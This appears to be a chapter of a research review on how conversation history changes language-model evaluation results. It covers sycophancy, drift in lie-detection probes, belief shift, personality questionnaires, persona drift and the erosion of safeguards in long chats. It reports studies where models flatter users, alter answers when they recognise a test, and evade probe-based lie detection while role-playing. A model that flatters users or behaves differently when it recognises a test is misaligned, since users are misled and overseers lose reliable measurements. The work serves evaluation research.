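Users also influence a model without arguing, through what earlier conversations reveal about them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation with it, sending an average of 90 messages. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from an internet forum, where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong.

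Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, after a student's real chats, and with a short profile of the student that a language model had extracted from those chats. Many chat products store similar profiles as "memory".

| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change after real chats | Change with a stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
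| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Without history, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models. With a profile, its sycophancy rose to about 75%, far above GPT-5.1's. A single-turn test would miss this reversal in ranking because it leaves out the profile, which is only a few lines of text.

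The profile itself may not be responsible, because it came with an instruction to personalise the reply. The real chats had no such instruction, so the comparison mixes the effect of having information about the user with the effect of being told to adapt. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more. Information about the user also explains only part of the effect of real chats, since synthetic conversations of the same length with nothing personal in them raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote all the replies in the real chats, so the other four models were answering after an off-policy prefix, meaning replies they had not written.

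### Probes fitted on single questions

Some researchers try to detect dishonesty from a model's internal state. They train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the list of numbers the model computes for a token and estimates, for example, whether the answer at that point is true. Such a probe could reveal a lie even when the reply sounds sincere, provided its output means the same thing throughout a conversation.

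Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They supplied both "Yes" and "No" as answers to general factual questions and fitted a probe that gives a high score $\phi$ to true answers. For a set of questions $q_i$ with true answers $a_i^+$ and false answers $a_i^-$, they then calculated

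$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

The margin is positive when the probe separates true from false correctly and negative when it reverses them. At first, three turns about "opposite day", on which every answer must be false, were enough to make the margin negative. The probe might therefore have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which in an ordinary conversation is also the true one. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data.

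The improved probe still failed in longer conversations. After the model claimed to be conscious in one conversation, or praised the power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god in another, the margin stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic. Whether Gemma had written the earlier replies made little difference. When a script had two models argue for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories on such topics had much weaker effects. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these shifts as the model playing a role rather than a change in its underlying knowledge.

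Either way, a lie-detection probe fitted on single questions could classify the chakra claims as true and fail to flag them. Its accuracy on new single questions doesn't rule this out, because those questions also have no conversation before them.

A probe whose readings are reversed still contains information, since one with an AUROC of 0.05 separates true from false as well as one with 0.95, but with the labels swapped. Guessing scores 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues this for a model trained to deceive in some contexts, where a probe fitted on a mixture of contexts recovers the truth. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested probes for a related property, whether a question lacks the information needed to answer it. For three of four models, probes fitted on single questions scored 0.20 to 0.55 on conversations. Probes fitted on conversation turns scored about 0.93. Part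 of that success may come from superficial cues, because a classifier that saw only the words of the user's messages scored 0.91.

Adding varied histories to the training data is therefore a sensible remedy, but the opposite-day examples show that adding only one kind may not be enough. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that current probes often fail when a system prompt gives the model a persona that denies facts. The paper leaves gradual drift over long conversations to future work.

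### Which single-turn scores carry over

Scores on general knowledge carry over best, as long as the conversation is about something else. Lampinen and colleagues also measured how often Gemma 3 27B answered correctly:

| Questions about | Empty conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
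| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The single-turn score of 99% on general facts was still a fair guide after these extreme conversations, but the single-turn score of 78% on chakras was useless after the conversation about chakras. These results come from only one model and two conversations. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) varied the length of conversations around yes/no questions and found different effects in each of three models, so testers should check a sample of questions for each model before relying on its single-turn score.

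Accuracy about images carries over less well to conversation, and so do improvements in that accuracy. Yijiang Li and colleagues tested four methods for reducing hallucination, and only RLAIF-V consistently helped in conversation.

A single-turn test of steadfastness is more informative when the model fails than when it passes. A model that accepts a wrong answer after one sentence has already failed, but one that resists the first objection may give in to the tenth. Model rankings are somewhat more reliable than absolute scores. On false assumptions, the four commercial models in *SPINE* kept nearly the same order from turn 5 to turn 25, but small gaps were unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro were one point apart at turn 5 and 17 apart at turn 10. On stereotypes, Claude Sonnet 5 trailed GPT-5.6 Terra by 9 points at turn 5 and by only 1 at turn 25. These rankings don't account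 for stored profiles, which changed the order of models in the study by Jain and colleagues.

There is little basis for carrying consistency scores over to long conversations, because a long history can change both the model's statement and the belief that the tester compares it with. Asking the question again in a copy of the conversation doesn't solve this, because the copy still contains the user's pressure. Shapira and colleagues told the model that only a neutral grader would see its answer, which removes the user as the audience but leaves the earlier arguments in place.

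## Stated values, beliefs and personality over the course of a conversation

Testers can check a model's honesty by comparing its answers with the facts, but there is no factual answer to whether a country should ban single-use plastics. If a model supports a ban at the start of a conversation and opposes it later, testers can't mark either answer as wrong. They can only ask how much the answer depends on the conversation history, and whether any underlying trait of the model stays the same.

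### Statements, actions and personality scores

A stated value is the model's answer to a direct question about what it supports. A value shown in action is the position that a choice implies, for example when a model picks a vegan restaurant for a user who named no preference. A personality score is an average over questionnaire items. If $N_d$ items concern trait $d$ and $s_i$ is the model's score on item $i$, then

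$$S_d = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d} s_i.$$

Most studies use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood).

A shift in a stated value shows that the model now answers differently, perhaps because of a new argument or because it is agreeing with the user. A shift in action affects what the user gets, even if the model would still state its old opinion when asked. A shift in a personality score is the hardest to interpret because, when all the questionnaire items share one conversation, earlier answers can influence later ones and change the score even if nothing else has happened.

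### Beliefs after debate, persuasion and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after a long task. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one model tried to convince the other over ten rounds. Both tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions. In the two other tasks, nobody tried to persuade the model. The model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure, or researched such a figure on the web, and then answered 51 political survey questions. To measure actions, the researchers gave the model a job in which the available tools or options implied opposing positions.

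The table gives the percentage of statements and actions that changed.

| Model | Debate: statements | Debate: actions | Reading: statements | Reading: actions | Research: statements | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
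| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

Persuasion changed GPT-5's statements more than debate did, with 72.7% changing when the other model relied on facts. Deliberate argument had much larger effects than reading, but the two were tested on different questions. The researchers chose safety questions on which one model agreed to help and another refused, and models may be easier to persuade on such borderline cases than on gun control or abortion.

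Some of these changes would have occurred without any task in between. A model that gives one answer 70% of the time and the other 30% will change its answer in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of repetitions. The main results include no control in which the model answers the question twice without a task in between. GPT-5's 1.7% change after research suggests that its political statements vary little by chance, so most of its 13.5% change after reading is probably not due to chance. The figures for actions are less convincing because most models changed nearly as many actions after research as after reading, as would be expected if chance caused much of the change.

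The direction of the changes is better evidence that reading had an effect than their number is. The models' stated positions moved towards the politics of the text they read, and random variation would not do that consistently. Conservative texts had a larger effect, probably because the models started out mostly progressive and could move further in that direction.

Geng and colleagues also asked models to rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and counted movement away from a model's initial side as positive. By this measure, GPT-5 moved 29.2 points in debates and Claude Sonnet 4 moved 19.1. But the measure is biased upwards. A model that answers 40 or 60 at random either repeats its first answer and scores 0, or switches sides and scores 20, so it averages 10 points even when nothing has influenced it.

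The evidence that words and actions moved together is weak. In debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed more actions than statements, and DeepSeek V3.1 did the reverse. GPT-5's two rates in debates add up to less than 100%, so it could in principle have changed its statements on some questions and its actions on entirely different ones. Under persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their statements mostly in the early rounds, but their actions kept changing as the conversation grew, so a test that stopped after two rounds would have missed much of the change in actions.

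To find out which parts of a text changed a model's answers, the researchers masked the sentences most closely related to each survey topic. On a smaller set of topics, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts, whether or not the 200 most relevant sentences were masked. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than particular information. But the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 77% of Grok 4's answers, so a small amount of specific content could produce most of the effect.

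### Personality questionnaires that influence their own results

The number of questionnaire items in a prompt can change a model's personality score. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues divided a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches and started a new conversation for each batch. As the batch size rose from 1 to 20 items, GPT-4 rated itself more favorably. Its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change over the five traits was 1.2 times the standard deviation of human scores.

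The likely cause is that models can tell from several items together what kind of test it is. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When Salecha and colleagues announced the survey in the prompt, GPT-4's answers to single items shifted about as much as when it received five items at once. Recognising the test (evaluation awareness) was therefore enough to change its answers, even without earlier items in the context. Rewriting every item in reverse roughly halved the effect, so a tendency to agree with any statement can't be the whole explanation.

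Those models date from 2022 to 2024, but some newer ones show a similar pattern. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) addressed models as psychotherapy clients and gave them the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. A GPT-5 model with extended thinking scored 12 when given the seven items one at a time, which would indicate moderate anxiety in a person. It scored 0 when given all seven in a single prompt. Gemini 3.0 Pro's score instead rose from 15 to 19 with the single prompt. Gemini often recognised the questionnaires too, so recognition does not always lead to a healthier score.

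The order of items in a personality test changes some models' results but barely affects others'. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a 120-item test in a single conversation, with the items in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the five traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo were stable across the three orders, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when items were grouped by trait.

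A personality profile that stays stable when the test items are reordered can still depend heavily on conversation history. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo changed more than those of the other two models when each item had its own conversation instead of sharing one. A tester who varied only the item order would have called GPT-4-Turbo's personality robust and missed that its profile is different in the single-turn format.

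Sandhan and colleagues then changed the model's earlier answers in the transcript. Without these changes, the models chose the neutral option for only two or three of the 120 items. When the researchers changed every previous answer to neutral, the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely. The researchers attribute the GPT models' non-neutral answers to an intrinsic personality. The result could equally mean that these models are less likely to copy a pattern, which is little evidence of whether they have a personality.

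Keeping the history often makes answers more consistent between runs. When the researchers changed the order of the answer options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer in all three runs on 45% of items when each was asked alone and on 91% when they were asked in one conversation. But a model's answers can be consistent because each run begins with the same arbitrary answers and builds on them. To compare the accuracy of the two formats, the researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had rated. Keeping the history reduced the average error from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo. Random answers had an error of 8.21, so both formats were far from the human ratings.

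Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, tested 25 open models with 250 item orders. They set the temperature to zero, so that variation between orders came almost entirely from the conversation history. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, the answers to an item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. They call this substantial, but a model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. An effect of that size matters little for one item but could matter more for a trait score if the same order shifts several items the same way.

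They also compared answers to reworded items with and without history. Keeping the history made answers vary more in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less in the four larger ones. *CAPE* reports a similar pattern. With history, Llama-3.3-70B gave identical answers more often under all five prompt variations, but Llama-3.1-8B did so less often under three of them. Larger models seem better able to use their earlier answers as a guide, although four models are weak evidence for a rule about size.

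### One long interview or a fresh start for every question

Khadangi and colleagues tested the effect of accumulated history in 200 sessions with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Half of the sessions were continuous interviews, and in the other half every question opened a new conversation. The researchers also varied whether the interview was framed as therapy or as an ordinary autobiographical interview, and whether the interviewer was warm or neutral. They ran 25 sessions for each of the eight combinations of these three factors. They measured how often eleven themes, such as punishment, shame and fear of replacement, appeared in the model's account of its own training.

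Averaged over whole sessions, history made little difference. The gap between continuous and reset sessions was 0.13 standard deviations (95% CI −0.15 to 0.41). That interval rules out a large average effect but not a modest one. The effect differed significantly between model versions.

The difference between continuous and reset sessions also grew during the interview, which the average does not show. Both kinds of session began with 2.33 themes in the first answer, as expected, since the first question has no history in either. After that, the count rose by 0.044 per question in continuous sessions and fell by 0.037 in reset ones. At question 11, ChatGPT and Grok were each almost one standard deviation higher in continuous sessions, whereas Gemini was about equally high in both.

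The themes already appeared in first answers, so accumulated history can't be their only source. The way the interviewer spoke had a larger effect than history. In a separate set of 100 sessions, GAD-7 anxiety scores reached the moderate or severe range in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% with one using the style of cognitive therapy. No session reached that range with a neutral interviewer or one who set firm boundaries. Claude mostly declined to play the client. The other models' anxiety scores therefore depend largely on how the interview is conducted.

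### Drift in the assistant's character

Developers train a chat model to play a particular character, a helpful and harmless assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for signs of the model leaving that character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The team, which includes researchers at Anthropic, had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its internal lists of numbers for each role and for the ordinary assistant. Subtracting the mean over the roles from the assistant's average gives a direction,

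$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}},$$

and the amount of $v$ in a reply indicates how close the model is to its default character.

The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever of the three other models played the user.

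The model may appear to drift mostly because it is responding to the user's latest message, and the user's messages become more emotional or more philosophical as the conversation goes on. The data fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a gradual change that builds up over the turns. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to send the same last message after different histories.

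Position along the axis matters for safety. In a two-turn test, replies to harmful questions were more often harmful when the first reply had been further from the default (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), and very rarely harmful when it had been close. Lu and colleagues also kept the model near its default by editing its internal state:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

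This changes the amount of $v$ only when it falls below $\tau$, raising it to $\tau$. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, it cut harmful replies to prompts designed to elicit them by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

Questionnaires may fail to detect changes in a model's personality. *Stable Personas* (2026) assigned personalities of different strengths to models, including GPT 5.1, and assessed them over 18 turns. For the strongest personalities, the models' self-reports changed by only 0.20 points between turn 6 and turn 18. Observer ratings of how strongly the models expressed these personalities fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the personality.

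Repeating a questionnaire in new conversations doesn't solve the problem either. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models playing patients completed a symptom questionnaire, and nearly a third of the items received the same score in all 50 separate conversations. Yet in four of the five models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, symptom scores rose over nine exchanges of neutral dialogue.

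### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in ChatGPT. Its safeguards for users in distress work better in short exchanges, and over a long one "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI saw this effect in its own product but gave no failure rates.

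OpenAI has since reported progress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, describes a test using long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't calculate how often the models still fail. All of these figures predate the GPT-6 models.

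The 2026 work also shows why a model's behaviour should sometimes depend on history. A question that is harmless on its own may need a very different answer if the user talked about hurting someone ten messages earlier. Stability, like steadfastness, is a poor target by itself, because a model that gave the same answer in both cases would look perfectly stable but be less safe.

### Stable values or values relative to a context

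These results could mean that a model has stable values and history distorts the answers that testers use to measure them. They could also mean that a model's values exist only relative to a context, so there are no stable values to distort. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) takes the second view and describes a model's personality as a distribution that changes with the situation. Tosato and colleagues suggest that this happens because training on text by countless people teaches a model to simulate many personalities at once. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the similar argument that developers never fully define the assistant character and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data.

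The scores alone cannot decide between the readings. For any model $m$ and history $h$, a tester can write

$$V(m, h) = v(m) + b(m, h),$$

where $v(m)$ is the model's average score over a set of histories and $b(m,h)$ is the deviation after one of them. This works for any numbers whatsoever. Suppose a model's score for caution is 80 after conversations about code and 40 after conversations about feelings. Its average is 60 if the two are equally common and 44 if nine conversations in ten are about feelings. To call $v(m)$ the model's real value, a tester has to show that it predicts something beyond the scores used to calculate it, such as the model's behaviour when nobody is asking about values.

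Questionnaire scores are a poor guide to the values and traits that models express when answering real requests. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. They used 104 real requests, each with five possible replies that earlier research had linked to particular values or traits. They calculated a second profile from the probability that a model assigned to each reply, then compared it with the model's questionnaire results. The table shows the average rank correlations.

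| Comparison | Ten basic values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies to requests and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies to requests and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The agreement between questionnaires seems to come partly from their wording, which makes it weaker evidence of stable values. Items such as "Is helpful and unselfish with others" make it obvious which trait they measure. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make this less obvious, the models answered items on the same trait less consistently. The low correlations do not simply mean that the requests measure something unrelated to values, because among people, questionnaire results did predict which of these replies a person would identify with.

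The correlations for single models are unreliable, especially for the Big Five, where each compares only five ranks. They range from −0.80 to 0.90. The method also scores replies that the researchers supplied, which may differ from what the model would write itself. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of correlation is large and remained after several changes to the scoring.

This finding weakens the first reading in its usual form, which treats the questionnaire score from an empty conversation as the true value. It does not establish the second reading, because Song and colleagues presented every request without a conversation history. A model could describe itself differently after every conversation and still handle ordinary requests the same way.

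A better test would measure the values a model expresses in replies to ordinary requests after several different histories, and give it a values questionnaire after the same histories. If only the questionnaire answers changed, history would be distorting the model's description of itself while its behaviour stayed stable. If the replies to ordinary requests changed too, the values that users encounter would depend on context. The requests would have to be unrelated to the histories, since otherwise a changed reply might only reflect relevant information in the history.

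The existing evidence leans towards the second reading. The experiments on belief shift found changes in actions as well as in words, but lacked the control needed to establish how many. In *Stable Personas*, behaviour changed while the self-description stayed the same, which is the opposite of what the distortion account predicts. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), Mixtral-8x7B played fictional characters, and the ranking of these characters on a given value became less stable as the simulated conversations grew longer. But context does not make models unpredictable. All three models in the work on the assistant axis stayed in their assistant character when helping with code and moved away from it in emotional conversations. In such a case, the pattern of responses to different situations is stable, and a single score from an empty conversation captures only one point of it.

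## Randomised and counterbalanced histories

A tester who wants to learn more than a model's score in an empty conversation has to choose which histories each question will follow. Medical researchers face a similar choice in crossover trials, where each patient takes several treatments in turn and one may still be acting when the next begins. Their designs also work for language models, with questions in place of treatments and conversations in place of patients. Many of these designs use counterbalancing, so that each question appears equally often in each position.

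### Fresh conversations, two orders and random orders

Opening a new conversation for every question prevents carryover. Psychologists can get this protection only by recruiting more people. *Can Adults Accurately Judge Child Weight Status?*, for example, gave each of its three conditions to a separate group, in case participants carried a strategy from one condition into another. Resetting a model also uses fewer tokens than continuing one long conversation, because the program doesn't have to resend earlier exchanges. But the resulting score only shows how the model behaves with no conversation history.

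The split ballot measures how each answer changes when its question comes second, but not why. If people or models answer a question about taxes differently after one about crime, a question about the weather might have had the same effect. The design also works poorly for long tests. If a tester reverses the order of ten questions, for example, the fifth question only moves to sixth place.

Drawing a new random order for each conversation spreads the questions over all positions and all neighbours, so the average score across conversations estimates the average over every possible order. In a small test, the balance is only rough. With four questions and four random orders, a given question has only a 9% chance of appearing once in each position. Li and Ding point out that if every conversation uses the same random order, the average converges to the score for that order, however many conversations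 the tester runs.

### The Williams design

In a Latin square, each question appears once in each position. The easiest one to write is ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC, but B follows A three times and never follows C or D. *A multi-mechanism partial counterbalancing approach for multi-session esports performance research* presents a square of this kind for six categories of game settings. The second category comes right after the first in five of the six groups, and the remaining group starts with it. The study adds three other safeguards, but the square alone could not separate the effect of a category from the effect of the one before it.

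Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, described squares that also balance the immediately preceding treatment. With four questions, such a design needs four conversations:

| Conversation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C | AB, BD, DC |
| 2 | B | C | A | D | BC, CA, AD |
| 3 | C | D | B | A | CD, DB, BA |
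| 4 | D | A | C | B | DA, AC, CB |

Every position column contains each letter once. The last column contains all 12 ordered pairs once, so each question immediately follows each of the others once. The tester builds each new row by moving every letter in the previous row one step along the alphabet, with A coming after D. The steps within the first row are one letter (A to B), two letters (B to D) and three letters (D to C, passing A and B). Because these three steps differ, no pair occurs twice.

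Counterbalancing $n$ questions takes $n$ orders if $n$ is even and $2n$ if $n$ is odd. *StochasT* (Qing, Mao and Gong, 2026) avoids this doubling for odd sets by adding a dummy question that doesn't count towards the score.

The Williams design balances only which question comes immediately before each one. In the square above, A never comes two places before C. Earlier questions can affect a language model's answers because the whole conversation stays in the input. Li and Ding found that verdicts three places back still influenced two of their three judges. *Experimental Designs Balanced for Pairs of Residual Effects* (1950) extends the balance to the two preceding treatments, but this requires $n(n-1)$ orders for $n$ treatments. Ten questions would need 90 conversations instead of 10, and covering every possible order would take 3,628,800.

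A Williams design offers only a small gain over random orders. Li and Ding simulated judges choosing the best of six items, using 6, 12 or 18 conversations. For a judge that treated the first item very differently from the rest, the design raised the chance of picking the best item by 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points. It brought no gain for a judge that treated all positions nearly alike. It also made little difference when they used a statistical model to estimate the effects of position and earlier answers, instead of taking simple averages. Balancing is therefore most useful for small sets of questions and few conversations.

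### Separating the question, its position and the question before

Suppose conversation $c$ asks question $q$ in position $p$, right after question $r$. A regression can divide the score into parts:

$$Y = \mu + \alpha_q + \pi_p + \lambda_r + b_c + \varepsilon.$$

The coefficients have a definite meaning only if the $\alpha$ values average zero and the $\lambda$ values do too. In first position, $\pi$ and $\lambda$ are both zero.

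| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mu$ | The score on an average question in first position |
| $\alpha_q$ | How much higher the model scores on question $q$ than on an average question under the same conditions |
| $\pi_p$ | The change from first position to position $p$ after an average preceding question |
| $\lambda_r$ | The further change when the preceding question is $r$ |
| $b_c$ | How far conversation $c$ as a whole lies above or below the average |
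| $\varepsilon$ | Everything else, including chance in sampling |

If $\mu$ is 80 points, $\alpha_B$ is −5, $\pi_3$ is −6 and $\lambda_C$ is 4, the expected score on B when it comes third, after C, is 80 − 5 − 6 + 4 = 73. The single-turn score on B is $\mu + \alpha_B$, or 75, so the expected history effect is −2 points.

Even in a perfectly balanced design, simple averages can be slightly wrong because no question follows itself. If C lowers the next score by 8 points more than an average question does, this affects one score for each of the other three questions but none of C's. In the four-question design, that makes C's average 2 points too high. The regression corrects for this.

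Under the model, C has the same effect on whichever question comes next. This assumption can fail badly for yes/no questions, since Armstrong found that the direction of carryover depended mainly on the later question. The tester then needs a separate coefficient for each of the 12 ordered pairs. These can't be estimated from one Williams square, because each pair occurs only once, in a fixed position. For instance, B follows A only when B is second, so the effect of A on B can't be separated from any special effect of B being second. Li and Ding repeat the square several times and randomly assign the questions to the letters each time, so that a pair of questions can occur in different positions.

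For pass-or-fail scores, the same kind of model works better in log-odds, which keep its predictions between 0% and 100%. Li and Ding's version uses the preceding answers instead of the preceding question. For Claude Haiku 4.5, accepting the previous item lowered the log-odds of accepting the current one by 1.055, which would reduce a 60% chance to about 34%. Acceptances two and three places back lowered the log-odds by a further 0.380 and 0.311. Li and Ding checked their fitted models of the three judges by predicting how verdicts would follow one another in 100 new conversations per judge. Of the 36 observed rates, 34 fell inside the 95% prediction intervals.

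### Changing one part of the history

Order designs show whether history matters across a set of questions. To measure the effect of one particular feature of the history, a tester can use a paired comparison, in which the model answers the same question after two histories that differ only in that feature, such as the earlier Yes or No in Armstrong's test.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because some questions are hard under any history. With $n$ questions, a standard deviation $\sigma$ between question scores and a correlation $\rho$ between the scores under the two histories, the standard error of the average difference is

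$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.40 and $\rho$ is 0.9, using the same 100 questions for both histories gives a standard error of 0.018, compared with 0.057 when each history gets 100 different questions. The result applies only to the two chosen histories, and *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* notes that replay results apply only to the recorded user messages.

An empty conversation is often a poor baseline because it differs from a real one in both content and length. Neutral filler, such as unrelated factual exchanges, keeps the form of a conversation without the content under study. Length-matched filler also has the same number of words or tokens as the real conversation, as in the test that repeated the word "Acknowledged". However, no filler is completely neutral, as Temkit's factual exchanges showed with Llama 3.2 3B.

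Experiments on people use filler to give participants time to forget earlier items. In *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, each participant rated 120 target sentences among 252 fillers, with at least one filler between any two targets. A model still has every earlier question in its input, word for word, so filler moves those questions further back without removing them.

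A tester can study several features at once by testing every combination of them. Suppose each conversation is short or long, on the same topic as the question or a different one, friendly or hostile in tone, and contains earlier replies from the tested model or another model. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. With 10 conversations for each, the tester can estimate each feature's average effect by comparing 80 conversations with the other 80. If the tester instead used one baseline and changed one feature at a time, the same 160 conversations would form five groups of 32, and the standard errors would be about 1.6 times as large.

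Crossing also reveals interactions, such as a hostile tone that matters only in long conversations. Interactions are harder to detect, because in this design the standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect. In their interviews, Khadangi and colleagues crossed framing, warmth and history, and kept the questions in the same order with and without history. Which model wrote the earlier replies is worth crossing too, because Huang and colleagues reached different conclusions about old replies depending on which model had written them.

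Researchers who work with recorded chats cannot assign histories freely. *DelusionEval* (2026), a benchmark for chatbot behaviour linked to users' delusions, varies how many earlier messages of a real conversation the model receives. It keeps only the cases with exactly the required number, since there may be too few earlier messages near the start of a conversation. It also fits a regression on the number of earlier messages and how often the assistant had already shown the behaviour, which helps separate the effect of length from that of the assistant's earlier behaviour. But only long conversations can supply long histories, and people who chat for a long time may differ from those who stop early. Comparing all lengths on the same long conversations would avoid that problem.

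### Many histories or many samples

A tester with money for 1,000 answers can collect all of them after one history or spread them over many. Let $s_h$ be the standard deviation of the model's true score between histories, and $s_e$ the standard deviation between repeated samples after the same history. With $H$ randomly chosen histories and $K$ samples after each, a sample's score is the overall mean plus a deviation for its history plus a deviation of its own. Averaging leaves $H$ independent history deviations and $HK$ independent sample deviations, so the variance of the mean is

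$$\frac{s_h^2}{H} + \frac{s_e^2}{HK}.$$

More samples reduce only the second term. With $s_h$ = 0.15 and $s_e$ = 0.40, which would fit a pass-or-fail question that the model gets right about three quarters of the time, the standard errors are:

| Histories | Samples per history | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.151 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.014 |

If all the samples follow the same history, even a million of them would leave a standard error of 0.15 when estimating the average across histories. The tester could not detect this from the 1,000 answers, because their spread gives a standard error of 0.40/√1,000, or about 0.013. That estimate is correct for the one history tested but far too small for histories in general.

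Adding questions does not solve this if they all follow the same history. A benchmark of 500 questions with one fixed introduction still has $H$ = 1 for the introduction's overall effect. Effects that vary between questions may average out, but an introduction that makes the model more cautious on every question will still bias the average.

Writing a new history usually costs more than drawing another sample. If a history costs $c_h$ to prepare and each sample costs $c_e$, the most efficient number of samples per history is

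$$K = \frac{s_e}{s_h}\sqrt{\frac{c_h}{c_e}}.$$

With the same standard deviations and histories that cost ten times as much as a sample, this gives about eight samples per history. The tester can estimate $s_h$ from a pilot test. The expected variance between the average scores for different histories is $s_h^2 + s_e^2/K$, so the tester subtracts the sampling part, $s_e^2/K$, to estimate $s_h^2$.

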